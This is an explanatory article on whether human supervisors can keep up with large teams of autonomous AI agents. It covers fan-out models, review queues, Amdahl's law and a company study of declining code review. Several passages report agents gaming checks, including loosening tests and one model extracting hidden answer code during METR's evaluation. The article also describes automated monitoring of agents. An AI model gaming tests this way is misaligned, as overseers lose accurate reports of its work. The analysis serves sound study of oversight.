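# Human oversight of large teams of autonomous AI agents: can supervisors keep up with work done while they are away?

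## What it means to supervise a team of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages, over many steps towards a goal. An agent team is several agents working in parallel on the same project, often with one assigning tasks to the others. The supervisor is the person who is responsible for what the agents do and can inspect, correct or stop their work. When agents could work for only a few minutes at a time, supervisors saw most of the work as it happened. As of late 2026, some companies leave many agents running overnight or for days, and supervisors return to more finished work than one person can easily read. The question is whether supervisors can still know what the agents did, and catch and fix problems in time.

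Supervising AI agents resembles an older practice that engineers who run pipelines and waterworks call supervisory control. A machine runs by itself while a person checks on it now and then, or it carries out an instruction, reports back and waits. But a pump does much the same thing every day, so its operator knows what normal looks like. An agent may produce a new program or report each time, leaving the supervisor to judge something nobody has seen before.

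### How a team works and what it hands back

A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, makes it an agent. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes an action, such as a command to run, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then writes the next action, and this repeats until it marks the task as finished or reaches a limit. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, builds its test agents this way, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. There is no agreed definition of "agent", and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, does not choose among the existing ones. It uses "autonomy" only to mean automation without a human in the loop, without implying that an agent has a will of its own.

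A team forms when one of the tools starts other agents. This lead agent splits the goal into parts and writes an instruction for an agent to carry out each one. The agents return their results with short summaries, and the lead agent combines them. At Monks, the marketing agency of S4 Capital, developers until recently had to write detailed rules for how agents should divide tasks and pass work along. Its AI chief, Wesley ter Haar, told the trade publication Digiday that current models no longer need them (*At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*). This saves labour, and it also means that models write every instruction after the first. If the lead agent splits the goal badly, every agent below it works from the mistake. The supervisor's report is the lead agent's summary of what the other agents reported.

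Agents in a team can also share their findings as they work in parallel. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the results of a project in which agents did this while working on an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. By those rules, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. According to Anthropic's own account, *When AI builds itself*, the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

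Such a run usually produces finished work (changed code, a document, a table), a short report and a log of every action. The report is quick to read, but a model wrote it, and it is a less direct record of what happened than the log, which can run to thousands of entries.

### Pull requests and code review

Most of the evidence on how people check agents' work comes from software, where teams already had a checkpoint for one person to examine another's work. A team keeps its program in a shared code base, which as a rule nobody edits directly. A developer or an agent changes a separate copy and opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the change into the shared version. The pull request includes a description and shows each line added or removed, and the team's automated tests usually run on it at once. In code review, another developer then reads the change, comments, asks for corrections,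 and approves or rejects it. After approval, somebody merges the change. Colleagues then build on it, and customers may receive it.

The site that hosts the code records who opened each pull request, who approved it, when, and with what comments. Researchers can therefore go back and count reviews, which is close to impossible for a marketing plan or a legal memo. They have to interpret the counts with some care, because a reviewer can approve code without reading it.

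### Twenty agents overnight

In an invented but ordinary example, an engineer maintains the software of an online shop. At 18:00 she has twenty jobs to do, including fixing a checkout page that crashes on old phones, speeding up a slow search, updating an old payment library and answering management's question about why refunds rose in the spring. She writes a paragraph describing each job, starts twenty agents and goes home.

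At 09:00, seventeen pull requests are waiting for the supervisor, each with a tidy description and passing tests. The report on refunds is eleven pages long. One agent has been stopped since 18:40 because it needed a password. Another left a note saying that its job was impossible as described. Together, the agents have worked for up to 300 hours. If she spends her whole eight-hour day checking, she has 24 minutes for each agent's night of work.

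She has to determine whether the agent did each task. Passed tests are some evidence, but the agent may have written those tests itself or loosened one it couldn't pass. Work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to fix, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes about OpenAI's research agents. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight (OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)). If the engineer's twenty jobs were all of the longer kind and resembled OpenAI's, roughly seven would be done and thirteen would not, and she might not be able to tell which from the look of the pull requests.

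She also has to find out whether the agents did anything else, which is harder because a pull request shows only what changed in the code. The agent that replaced the payment library may also have sent trial orders to the live payment provider, or rented a server and left it running. Those actions appear in the log, if they appear anywhere, and she would have to search for them without any particular reason to suspect them.

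The supervisor then decides whether to accept each change. A correct change can still be unwanted. For example, the search may be fast now because it leaves out sold-out items, which the sales team wants customers to see. Two pull requests that each work alone may break each other once both are merged. She can also accept or reject only work that is still waiting for her, so she can't stop an e-mail that an agent sent to a supplier at 02:00.

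### Before, during and after

A person can oversee an agent before it acts, while it acts or after it has finished. Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent operates a web browser, allows all three. The user can edit the plan before the run begins, and the agent must get approval before an irreversible action such as a payment. During the run, the user can watch the browser and take it over. At the end, the system shows a summary with the final answer for the user to check.

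Approving each step gives the tightest control, because the supervisor can block a bad action before it happens. But the agent can't continue when nobody is there to approve its next step. If the engineer had insisted on approving every step, her twenty agents would have stopped at their first request a few minutes after 18:00 and waited until morning. People loosen this control even when they are at their desks. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a repost of Anthropic's findings on its coding agent Claude Code, reports that experienced users let actions through automatically more often than newcomers do, but also interrupt more. They have moved from approving steps to watching and intervening, which takes less time but depends on noticing when something goes wrong. Inspecting the work afterwards suits an unattended night because nobody has to be present,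 but it comes too late to stop anything irreversible.

So when people go home during a run, they do their part of the oversight before it starts and after it ends. At 18:00 the engineer can still decide how precisely to describe each job, which passwords to give an agent, and how much it may spend. Ter Haar told Digiday that staff at Monks write the requirements before a run starts, and that the agents then test their code against those requirements and review each other's work. Overnight, software does the monitoring. At Anthropic an automated monitor screens every agent action before it takes effect, and a second system goes through the records later. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, citing the company's figures, reports that the second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of them reach a person.

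### Formal and effective oversight

Formal oversight is the right to approve, reject or stop an agent's work. Oversight is effective when the person also has the knowledge, time and power to notice a fault and change the outcome. The engineer has formal oversight of all seventeen pull requests because nothing merges without her approval. How effective that oversight is depends on whether she understands payment code, what she can find in 24 minutes, and whether any fault she finds can still be undone. Some clients of Monks seem concerned with this last condition, since they want every agent in one registry where they can switch it off.

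In a small experiment reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at the same time in Magentic-UI, with every means of control that the system offers. Participants and their agents still made mistakes. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, they failed in one of nine attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a log that showed three items added to the cart, when the cart held only two.

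That participant had a log, a live view of the browser and the right to intervene, but still misunderstood what had happened. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the usual practice of describing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". The study had only twelve participants, all new to the system, and its findings on shopping may not apply to programming. Still, these participants were present while the agents worked. Several said they would rather leave the system running and come back later, and one remarked that going back is hard if you have missed the point when something happened.

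### How long agents run, and how many

The number people quote most often here is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a human, not how long the agent can run alone. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its test tasks, mainly in software, and times them. It then runs each agent several times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. An agent that spends forty minutes on a job that takes a person six hours has done a six-hour task. The success rate on an individual task near the horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

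Horizons grew from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR then warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the new horizon at about a human work week, doubling every 3.6 months, but it takes this from another news report, so the figure is third-hand.

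METR is an outside evaluator, which gives its measure some credibility, but METR itself points out weaknesses. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, unlike most real work. Results also become more sensitive to the method of analysis as agents reach the top of the test. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent values by up to 20%. Agents also cheat on the tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold, including one case where the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured horizon then depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. The engineer has the same problem with her passed tests, because her agents may have cheated to pass them.

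OpenAI reports that agents succeed slightly less than half the time on its researchers' real tasks that take two to four hours, far less than a work week. The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap proves charts like METR's badly mislead about real work. That goes a little far, since METR says openly that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and OpenAI's success rates depend on which tasks its researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI's figures are self-reported, but they are more useful to a supervisor because they describe work that people actually delegated.

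Most agent runs are short. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the median stretch of work without human intervention was about 45 seconds, and only the longest 0.1% passed 45 minutes in January 2026. At the other extreme, ter Haar told Digiday that coding agents at Monks had worked for 36 to 48 hours while "not making mistakes". This is one executive's account of his own firm's agents, and the claim about mistakes deserves more doubt than the claim about hours.

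The largest count comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at "over 30,000". The company counted its own agents, and the total does not show how many each person supervised. OpenAI's numbers, also self-reported, come closer to showing this. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), relays that agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers had run at least four agents at once, and over a tenth had run at least sixteen. The engineer with twenty agents would be a heavy user there, though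 probably not the heaviest.

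## How many agents one person can supervise

Review capacity is the amount of agent work that the available people can examine properly in a given time. For the engineer with twenty agents it was one eight-hour day. Whether that is enough depends on how long an agent can work before it needs a person and how long the person then takes. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers who wanted one operator to run several robots wrote down the relation between these two times and then tested it on people.

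### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the name fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. They assume that a robot's performance declines once the operator turns away. Its neglect time is how long the performance takes to fall below an acceptable level, and the interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put things right. A robot that needs 10 minutes of attention in every hour takes up a sixth of the operator's time, so the operator has room for six. In general:

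fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an AI agent works alone for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, one person can supervise up to 50/10 + 1 = 6 such agents. The supervisor spends ten minutes on each and returns to the first just as its 50 minutes run out. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the formula for robots: the ratio is the number of other robots the operator can serve while the first works alone, and the added one is the first robot. The paper treats the result as an upper bound for identical, independent robots. In a mixed team, each robot's neglect time, which is how long it can work alone, has to be long enough for the operator to serve all the others. By that test, an agent that needs help every 15 minutes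 can't share a supervisor with two others that take ten minutes each, because serving those two takes 20 minutes.

With a fan-out of six, fewer than six agents may be working at once. Olsen and Wood note in *Fan-out* that a car keeps moving while somebody steers it, whereas a factory robot stands still during setup and then runs for days or months. If an agent stops while the supervisor reads its work, only five of the six are working at any moment.

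The formula also assumes that the operator turns to each robot the instant it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a vehicle spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another one or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

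If the agents in the example wait an average of 15 minutes for the supervisor, the formula gives 50/25 + 1 = 3 agents, half the earlier figure.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits by having twelve people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew themselves, and participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Dealing with a drone took 81.5 seconds on average. A drone that had to queue waited 35 seconds, but one whose trouble the participant had overlooked waited 264 seconds. Including these waits reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise in the busier sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. When the software flagged upcoming busy periods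 and suggested schedule changes, participants became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The finding that unnoticed trouble caused much longer waits than queueing is more reliable, and a later section discusses why attention fails.

### What operators managed in experiments

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared the formulas with people's performance. Twelve participants directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze. In each session, they had eight minutes to collect objects and get every robot out. To pick up an object, they had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for the judgement a real robot might need from a person. The number of objects collected rose with team size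 up to six robots, then levelled off, while participants lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was between four and six.

None of the four prediction methods gave that answer consistently. The basic formula predicted a higher fan-out when neglect time was measured with more robots, because participants kept interrupting the robots when they had two but let each one reach its destination when they had eight. Neglect time therefore depends on the supervisor's habits as well as on the machine, and anyone who measures it on a small team will underestimate what the same person can do with a larger one. Adding waiting time to the formula made its predictions more consistent but too low.

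The machine and the task matter at least as much. Olsen and Wood gave people 18 simulated robots each, far more than they could use, and counted how many were active on average. They ran this as a race with cash prizes because earlier participants, who were paid for their time, had just waited for it to run out. The controls were the same throughout, but the average was about 1.5 with robots that stopped at the first obstacle and 5.1 with robots that planned a way round nearby obstacles. With the planning robots in a maze with fewer obstacles, it rose to 9.1. This sixfold range within one laboratory is a good reason not to apply any particular number to AI agents.

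When Olsen and Wood made one type of robot five times as fast, fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, fell from 4.4 to 1.6 because each robot reached its next obstacle sooner and needed attention again. Similarly, an AI agent that finishes a job in ten minutes instead of fifty comes back for review five times as often, so the supervisor can run fewer agents unless each review becomes shorter.

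Crandall and colleagues also observed how people cope with too many robots by having 24 people manage three each. Completion times mostly matched predictions from tests of the robots one by one, but in complicated mazes with robots that needed a lot of steering, people finished sooner than predicted. People had placed the robots in different parts of the maze and ignored any robot whose part contained nothing to collect. This worked because any robot could do any of the jobs, so it would not work for the engineer, whose twenty agents each have a different job.

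### Longer unattended runs

Letting an agent work alone for longer raises fan-out only if review time grows by a smaller factor than run time. By the formula, lengthening the 50-minute run to 500 minutes raises fan-out from 6 to 51 if the review still takes 10 minutes. But ten times as much work usually leaves more to check, and if the review also grows tenfold, to 100 minutes, fan-out stays at 6.

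Reality is probably in between, because part of a review takes the same time no matter how long the agent ran. Olsen and Goodrich divide the operator's effort into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving it instructions. They suspect that understanding the situation does the most to limit how many robots one operator can handle, regardless of the robots' capabilities. The engineer who opens the payment change has to remember what she asked for and how the old code worked before she can judge the change.

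Suppose this takes her five minutes per job, and reading takes one minute for every ten minutes the agent worked. A 50-minute run then needs 10 minutes of review, as before, and fan-out is 6. A 500-minute run needs 55 minutes, and fan-out is about 10. Fan-out never passes 11, however long the runs become, because longer runs spread the five minutes over more work but don't reduce the reading needed for each hour of it. To get past 11, she has to read less per hour of agent work, which is safe only if she can judge the result without following the steps.

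Review time can also grow faster than the amount of work. If the engineer finds a mistake that the agent made in its second hour, she may have to recheck thirteen hours of later work that builds on it. A long run can need more preparation, too. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic and then works alone for a long time, but writing the orders takes so long that the operator is worse off than before. A supervisor who spends an afternoon specifying an overnight job should count the afternoon as interaction time.

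### The overnight backlog

Fan-out assumes that the supervisor is present whenever the agents are working, but the engineer's agents work through the 15 hours when she is away. They do 300 agent-hours of work in that time. Even a quick review, at two minutes per agent-hour, would take her ten hours, which is longer than her eight-hour workday.

The fan-out formula gives a higher number. If an hour of an agent's work needs two minutes of attention, the formula allows 60/2 + 1 = 31 agents. The supervisor can keep up with fewer because the agents work more hours than she does. In eight hours she can review 240 agent-hours, which is one night's work by sixteen agents, if she does nothing else all day. If the agents ran around the clock, she could keep up with ten.

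With twenty agents, the supervisor has two hours of reading left over at the end of each day, so after twenty working days she is 40 hours behind. If she reads the oldest work first, a pull request that arrives at that point will wait a full working week before she opens it. To stop the backlog from growing, she can get help, start fewer agents or read less carefully. The next section looks at which of these options companies have chosen.

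Trouble starts well before the work exceeds her capacity. Suppose that the agents run during the day and finish at irregular times, and that a review takes ten minutes on average. In some hours two jobs come in, in others eight. In a quiet hour the reviewer runs out of work, and she can't use the spare time to read jobs that don't exist yet. In a busy hour the jobs pile up. The closer she is to full capacity, the fewer quiet hours she has for working off the pile. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, jobs arrive at random and the time each one needs varies widely. If u is the share of her time that reviewing takes up, then:

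average wait = u / (1 − u) × average review time

| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait before a 10-minute review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 99% | 16 hours 30 minutes |

Raising a reviewer's workload from 90% to 99% of capacity adds a tenth to the work and makes the average wait eleven times as long. At 100%, the average wait and the queue grow without limit. Waits are shorter if jobs arrive more evenly and take similar amounts of time, and perfectly regular work would cause no waits as long as the reviewer had time for all of it. An agent team's overnight work arrives about as unevenly as possible, because the engineer receives all of it at 09:00 and the last pull request has to wait until she has dealt with the others.

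Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. If the engineer limited reviewing to 70% of her day, she could review 168 agent-hours, or the overnight work of about eleven agents.

The supervisor can at least choose what to read first. Olsen and Goodrich compare choosing which robot to attend to next with choosing which security camera a guard should watch. If the system shows each camera in turn, the guard can miss a quick intruder while looking at another picture. If it shows whichever camera detects the most movement, waving trees fill the screen on a windy night. A good reading order lets the supervisor see urgent faults sooner, but she still has ten hours of reading to do.

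### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made a related argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Part of a calculation can run in parallel and part has to run in sequence, and extra processors speed up only the parallel part. If p is the share of the original time that can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

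Suppose a project used to take 90 hours to produce and 10 hours for a person to review. If agents do the production ten times faster, it takes 9 hours and the whole project takes 19, about five times faster than before. If they do it a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 hours, about nine times faster. Even if they worked instantly, the 10 hours of review would remain, so the project could never be more than ten times faster. Once the agents are a hundred times faster, review takes up more than nine tenths of the project's time, up from one tenth, and speeding up the agents further would save less than an hour.

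The limit of ten holds only if review takes ten hours. Two reviewers who can divide the work cleanly would raise it to twenty. If review takes longer, say twenty hours, because there is no colleague who wrote the code and can explain it, the limit falls to five. The law also describes a single project of fixed size. A company that uses faster agents to do ten projects instead of one has ten times as much to review, so it ends up with the same kind of backlog as the engineer.

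A team that reports a speed-up beyond its limit must have changed how it reviews work. It may have found a quicker method that works equally well, or it may have stopped reading some of the work, and the speed-up alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Managers and employees

Companies have an older version of this problem, the span of control, which is the number of people who report directly to one manager. In 1933 the consultant V. A. Graicunas argued that relationships are what burden a manager, and that they multiply much faster than people do. He counted the manager's dealings with each subordinate and each possible group of them, and the subordinates' dealings with one another. Five subordinates make 100 possible relationships, and six make 222. The count exaggerates the burden, because nobody has to attend to all of them. But work by several people does have to fit together, and fan-out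 ignores this because it assumes the robots are independent. The engineer's seventeen pull requests form 136 pairs, and any pair could clash, though automated tests can find many of the clashes without her.

Early writers on management put the limit at five or six subordinates, assuming the manager actively monitored everyone's work. In 1951 Ralph Davis set different limits for different kinds of work, suggesting three to eight subordinates for senior managers and up to thirty for a shop-floor foreman. Nobody has found a single best number since. Managers can supervise more people when those people are capable and do similar work, and fewer when the managers have a lot else to do. By that reasoning, a supervisor could handle more agents if they were all updating the same library in different programs than if each had a separate problem, as the engineer's agents do.

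Managers can handle the larger spans because they leave most decisions to their staff and deal with the exceptions. This relies on employees recognizing exceptions and bringing them to the manager. The engineer's agent that stopped at 18:40 because it lacked a password brought her the problem, but the agent that made search faster by leaving out sold-out items didn't, because nothing in its instructions identified that as an exception.

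### An economic model of agent teams

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) uses the economics of employment contracts to work out an ideal team size. A designer chooses how many agents to use and how strongly to reward them. Each agent chooses how hard to work, and effort itself makes it worse off. The designer can't see each agent's effort, only a measure of the team's total output that contains random error. Ray assumes that this error grows faster and faster as agents are added, and that all agents are identical, respond to pay and dislike risk. The random error makes their pay uncertain, so the designer has to compensate them for the risk.

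From this Ray derives that the best team gets smaller as measurement gets noisier. He writes the variance of the error as G(n)σ², where n is the number of agents and σ is the basic error of measurement. The best team size satisfies

n·G′(n) − G(n) = 1 / (r·c·σ²)

where G′ is the rate at which G grows, r is the agents' dislike of risk and c is their cost of effort. If G grows with the square of the team size, doubling σ halves the best team. In that case, and whenever G is a power of n, the ideal reward doesn't change at all, and the designer should respond to worse measurement entirely by cutting the team.

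Ray then adds a supervisor, who can reduce the error by monitoring. If the bonus is fixed and G again grows as the square of the number of agents, doubling the agents calls for twice as much monitoring. The same proportional growth stopped longer runs from raising fan-out.

Ray's supervisor is a self-interested economic agent, which may itself be an AI system, and it can supply as much monitoring as it likes at a constant price per unit, whereas the engineer has only eight hours. The assumption that agents respond to pay is stranger. Ray suggests that software agents might avoid risk because a run of low payments could exhaust their budget and shut them down. That may describe some trading programs, but it doesn't describe a language model with a list of jobs. The paper tests none of this on data, and because it models average profit, it leaves out rare actions that do great damage. Its lesson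 for real teams is fairly modest. If a supervisor judges the work of a large team less accurately than that of a small one, the right team is smaller than the number of agents the company can afford to run. Ray assumes that accuracy falls in this way, and a company would have to measure whether it does for a particular team.

### How agents differ from robots and employees

In some respects, AI agents are easier to supervise than drones. Waiting for a supervisor does less harm, at least until other agents build on the unreviewed work, because it usually only makes a pull request late, whereas a drone may be flying into danger while it waits. A supervisor can also reread the log of what an agent did and can often undo a change to code.

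It is harder to know when an agent needs attention. In most of the experiments, a robot in trouble stopped or a warning appeared beside its button. But Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target while driving into a dead end, so its performance looks fine until it has to turn round. Similarly, an AI agent that has misunderstood its job can go on producing work that looks fine all night. Its true neglect time ends when it goes wrong, perhaps at 18:20, but the engineer finds this out only when she reviews the work. She can time how long her agents run without her, but that is only an upper limit on the neglect time the formula needs.

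The robot operators were also steering, which took between a few seconds and a minute or two each time, and their tasks lasted less than an hour. The supervisor of an agent team mostly reads finished work, and finding a subtle fault in it can take longer than redirecting a robot. This difference alone could make fan-out much lower for AI agents than the experiments suggest, or much higher where a quick test can show whether the result is right.

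Agents differ from employees mainly in speed. Employees work at about the pace their manager can follow, during roughly the same hours, so a manager of ten people receives ten people's work each day. An agent can produce in a night what would take a person much longer, and one supervisor can start another twenty by writing a paragraph for each. A manager also learns over the years whose work to check closely. This helps less with twenty agents that run on the same model, because they differ less from one another. If one of them misreads a certain kind of instruction, the others may well do the same. A supervisor who has spotted the mistake once can look for it in the other agents' work, but one who relies on the agents agreeing with each other may miss it.

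The number of AI agents one person can supervise depends mainly on how many minutes of review each hour of agent work needs, so neither the four to six robots of the maze experiment nor the thirty workers of the shop floor sets the limit. The roughly 46 agent-hours a day that OpenAI counted per researcher would take about an hour and a half to review at two minutes per agent-hour, but nearly eight hours at ten minutes.

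## What happens to review when there is more work than reviewers

A company whose agents produce more work than its staff can review has four options if it can't find more reviewers. It can let the work wait in a queue. It can spend less time reviewing each piece. It can give some or all of the work to an AI reviewer, a model that examines finished work before anybody accepts it. Or it can produce less by running fewer agents.

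*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, uses the term "oversight saturation" for when the volume of agents' activity overwhelms the people reviewing it. Reviewers then trust the output too readily or approve requests by reflex. This can happen long before any particular failure gets through. It is also harder to notice than a growing queue, because hurried approvals look the same in the records as careful ones.

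### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed record of an organisation with more work than reviewers comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They studied an unnamed mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, and put no limit on what engineers could spend on AI coding tools. It supplied the researchers with data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

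A simple comparison of AI users with other developers would have been misleading, because the early users were already opening far more pull requests before they had the tools. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output after first using AI with the same person's output before. They then took out whatever change occurred in the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Say one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. The share of the rise that belongs to AI is then 1.30/1.10, or about 18%. The researchers estimated this for all the developers at once with an equation of this form:

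log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of using AI + effect of that month + random error

The logarithm expresses each effect as a percentage change, so a developer who opens five pull requests a month can be compared with one who opens fifty.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the researchers' preferred estimate, AI use accounts for a rise of about 1.5 times. About 12% came when a developer first used the tools, and the rest built up over months of use. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, and other statistical methods gave smaller effects, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewers had more pull requests to read and more to read in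 each one.

### Who still read the code

There were also more active developers, so the company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with at least one written comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share with a silent approval, where a person approved the pull request without commenting, stayed at about half throughout.

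Because the total tripled, these percentages make the change look smaller than it was. For every 100 pull requests before the target, the company had about 310 by April 2026, and they divide up roughly as follows:

| Review by people | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that people commented on rose by about two thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. So nearly all of the extra work got a silent approval or no human review. Some silent approvals surely followed a careful reading that found nothing worth mentioning, but the records can't distinguish those from approvals where nobody read the code.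 The percentages imply that an AI reviewer examined at least half of the changes that no person reviewed.

At first, work at the company queued for review, though probably nobody decided that it should. During 2025 the time from first edit to merge grew for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests, until they took at least 66 hours. This delay shrank in early 2026, but human review had not returned to its old speed. Among pull requests on which a person had commented, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours at the peak and still took at least 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall delay shrank because fewer changes went through human review, and late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

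These review figures are trends for one whole company and lack the comparison between developers that supports the output estimate, so something else, such as a change in the company's review rules, could have contributed to them. Still, the decline in review affected all pull requests, and He and colleagues found no sign that reviewers were singling out AI-written code for less attention. The same author's AI-written and other pull requests in the same month were about equally likely to get a human review, and the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

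### Whether the lost review mattered

If human review had been catching serious faults, quality should have fallen as review declined. He and colleagues checked for this by measuring reverts and follow-up fixes. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the week after an AI-written change, its author was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than after other changes. But the author was also about five points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that the developer was busier rather than that the change was worse.

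Perhaps much of the human review had been unnecessary. Even before the surge, people were approving half of all pull requests without a comment. An AI reviewer that has already pointed out clumsy names and obvious bugs may also leave people with less to write, so fewer comments don't necessarily mean that people are reviewing less carefully.

Or perhaps the measures are too coarse to show the damage. A revert records a fault only if somebody noticed it and chose to undo the change rather than patch it. Reverts can also fall as a share of pull requests simply because the total has grown. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, against 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues didn't have the company's bug tracker, so they can't tell whether those fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. The data also leave out service failures and how hard the code will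 be to maintain. Most of the AI-written code arrived in the last few months of the study, so faults that take a year to surface would not appear in the data.

The test of follow-up fixes also can't show whether skipping review let faults through, because it compares AI-written changes with other changes, and people were about equally likely to review either kind. It can help show whether AI writes worse code.

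He and colleagues claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that seems right. Many of the lost reviews probably would not have caught anything urgent, since a company that relied on them heavily would likely have noticed the effects within months. It is still unclear whether losing them causes slower damage. A company could learn more by sending a random half of its low-risk changes to a person and the other half only to an AI reviewer, then counting failures in each group over the following year.

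The researchers also warn against treating this company as typical. It was enthusiastic about AI, had no spending limit and had many new projects, where AI raised output far more than in old code. They regard its gain in output as an upper limit on what other companies should expect. A company with a smaller gain would put less pressure on its reviewers.

### Figures from Anthropic and Faros

Anthropic describes the same pressure internally. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company calls human code review "a new bottleneck", which it connects to Amdahl's law. The figure counts lines of code, and Anthropic cautions that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which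 the company suspects was also somewhat high. Lines of code are still a reasonable measure of the load on reviewers, who have to read even the lines that weren't worth writing.

Anthropic has responded by having an AI reviewer read every proposed change before it can merge. The company gives no figure for how much of the code people still read, so a comparison with the 68% at the other company isn't possible.

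Some backlogs can't be cleared by checking the work less thoroughly. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in widely used software. According to Anthropic, the delay is now in patching such flaws rather than finding them, and each one stays open to attack until someone patches it.

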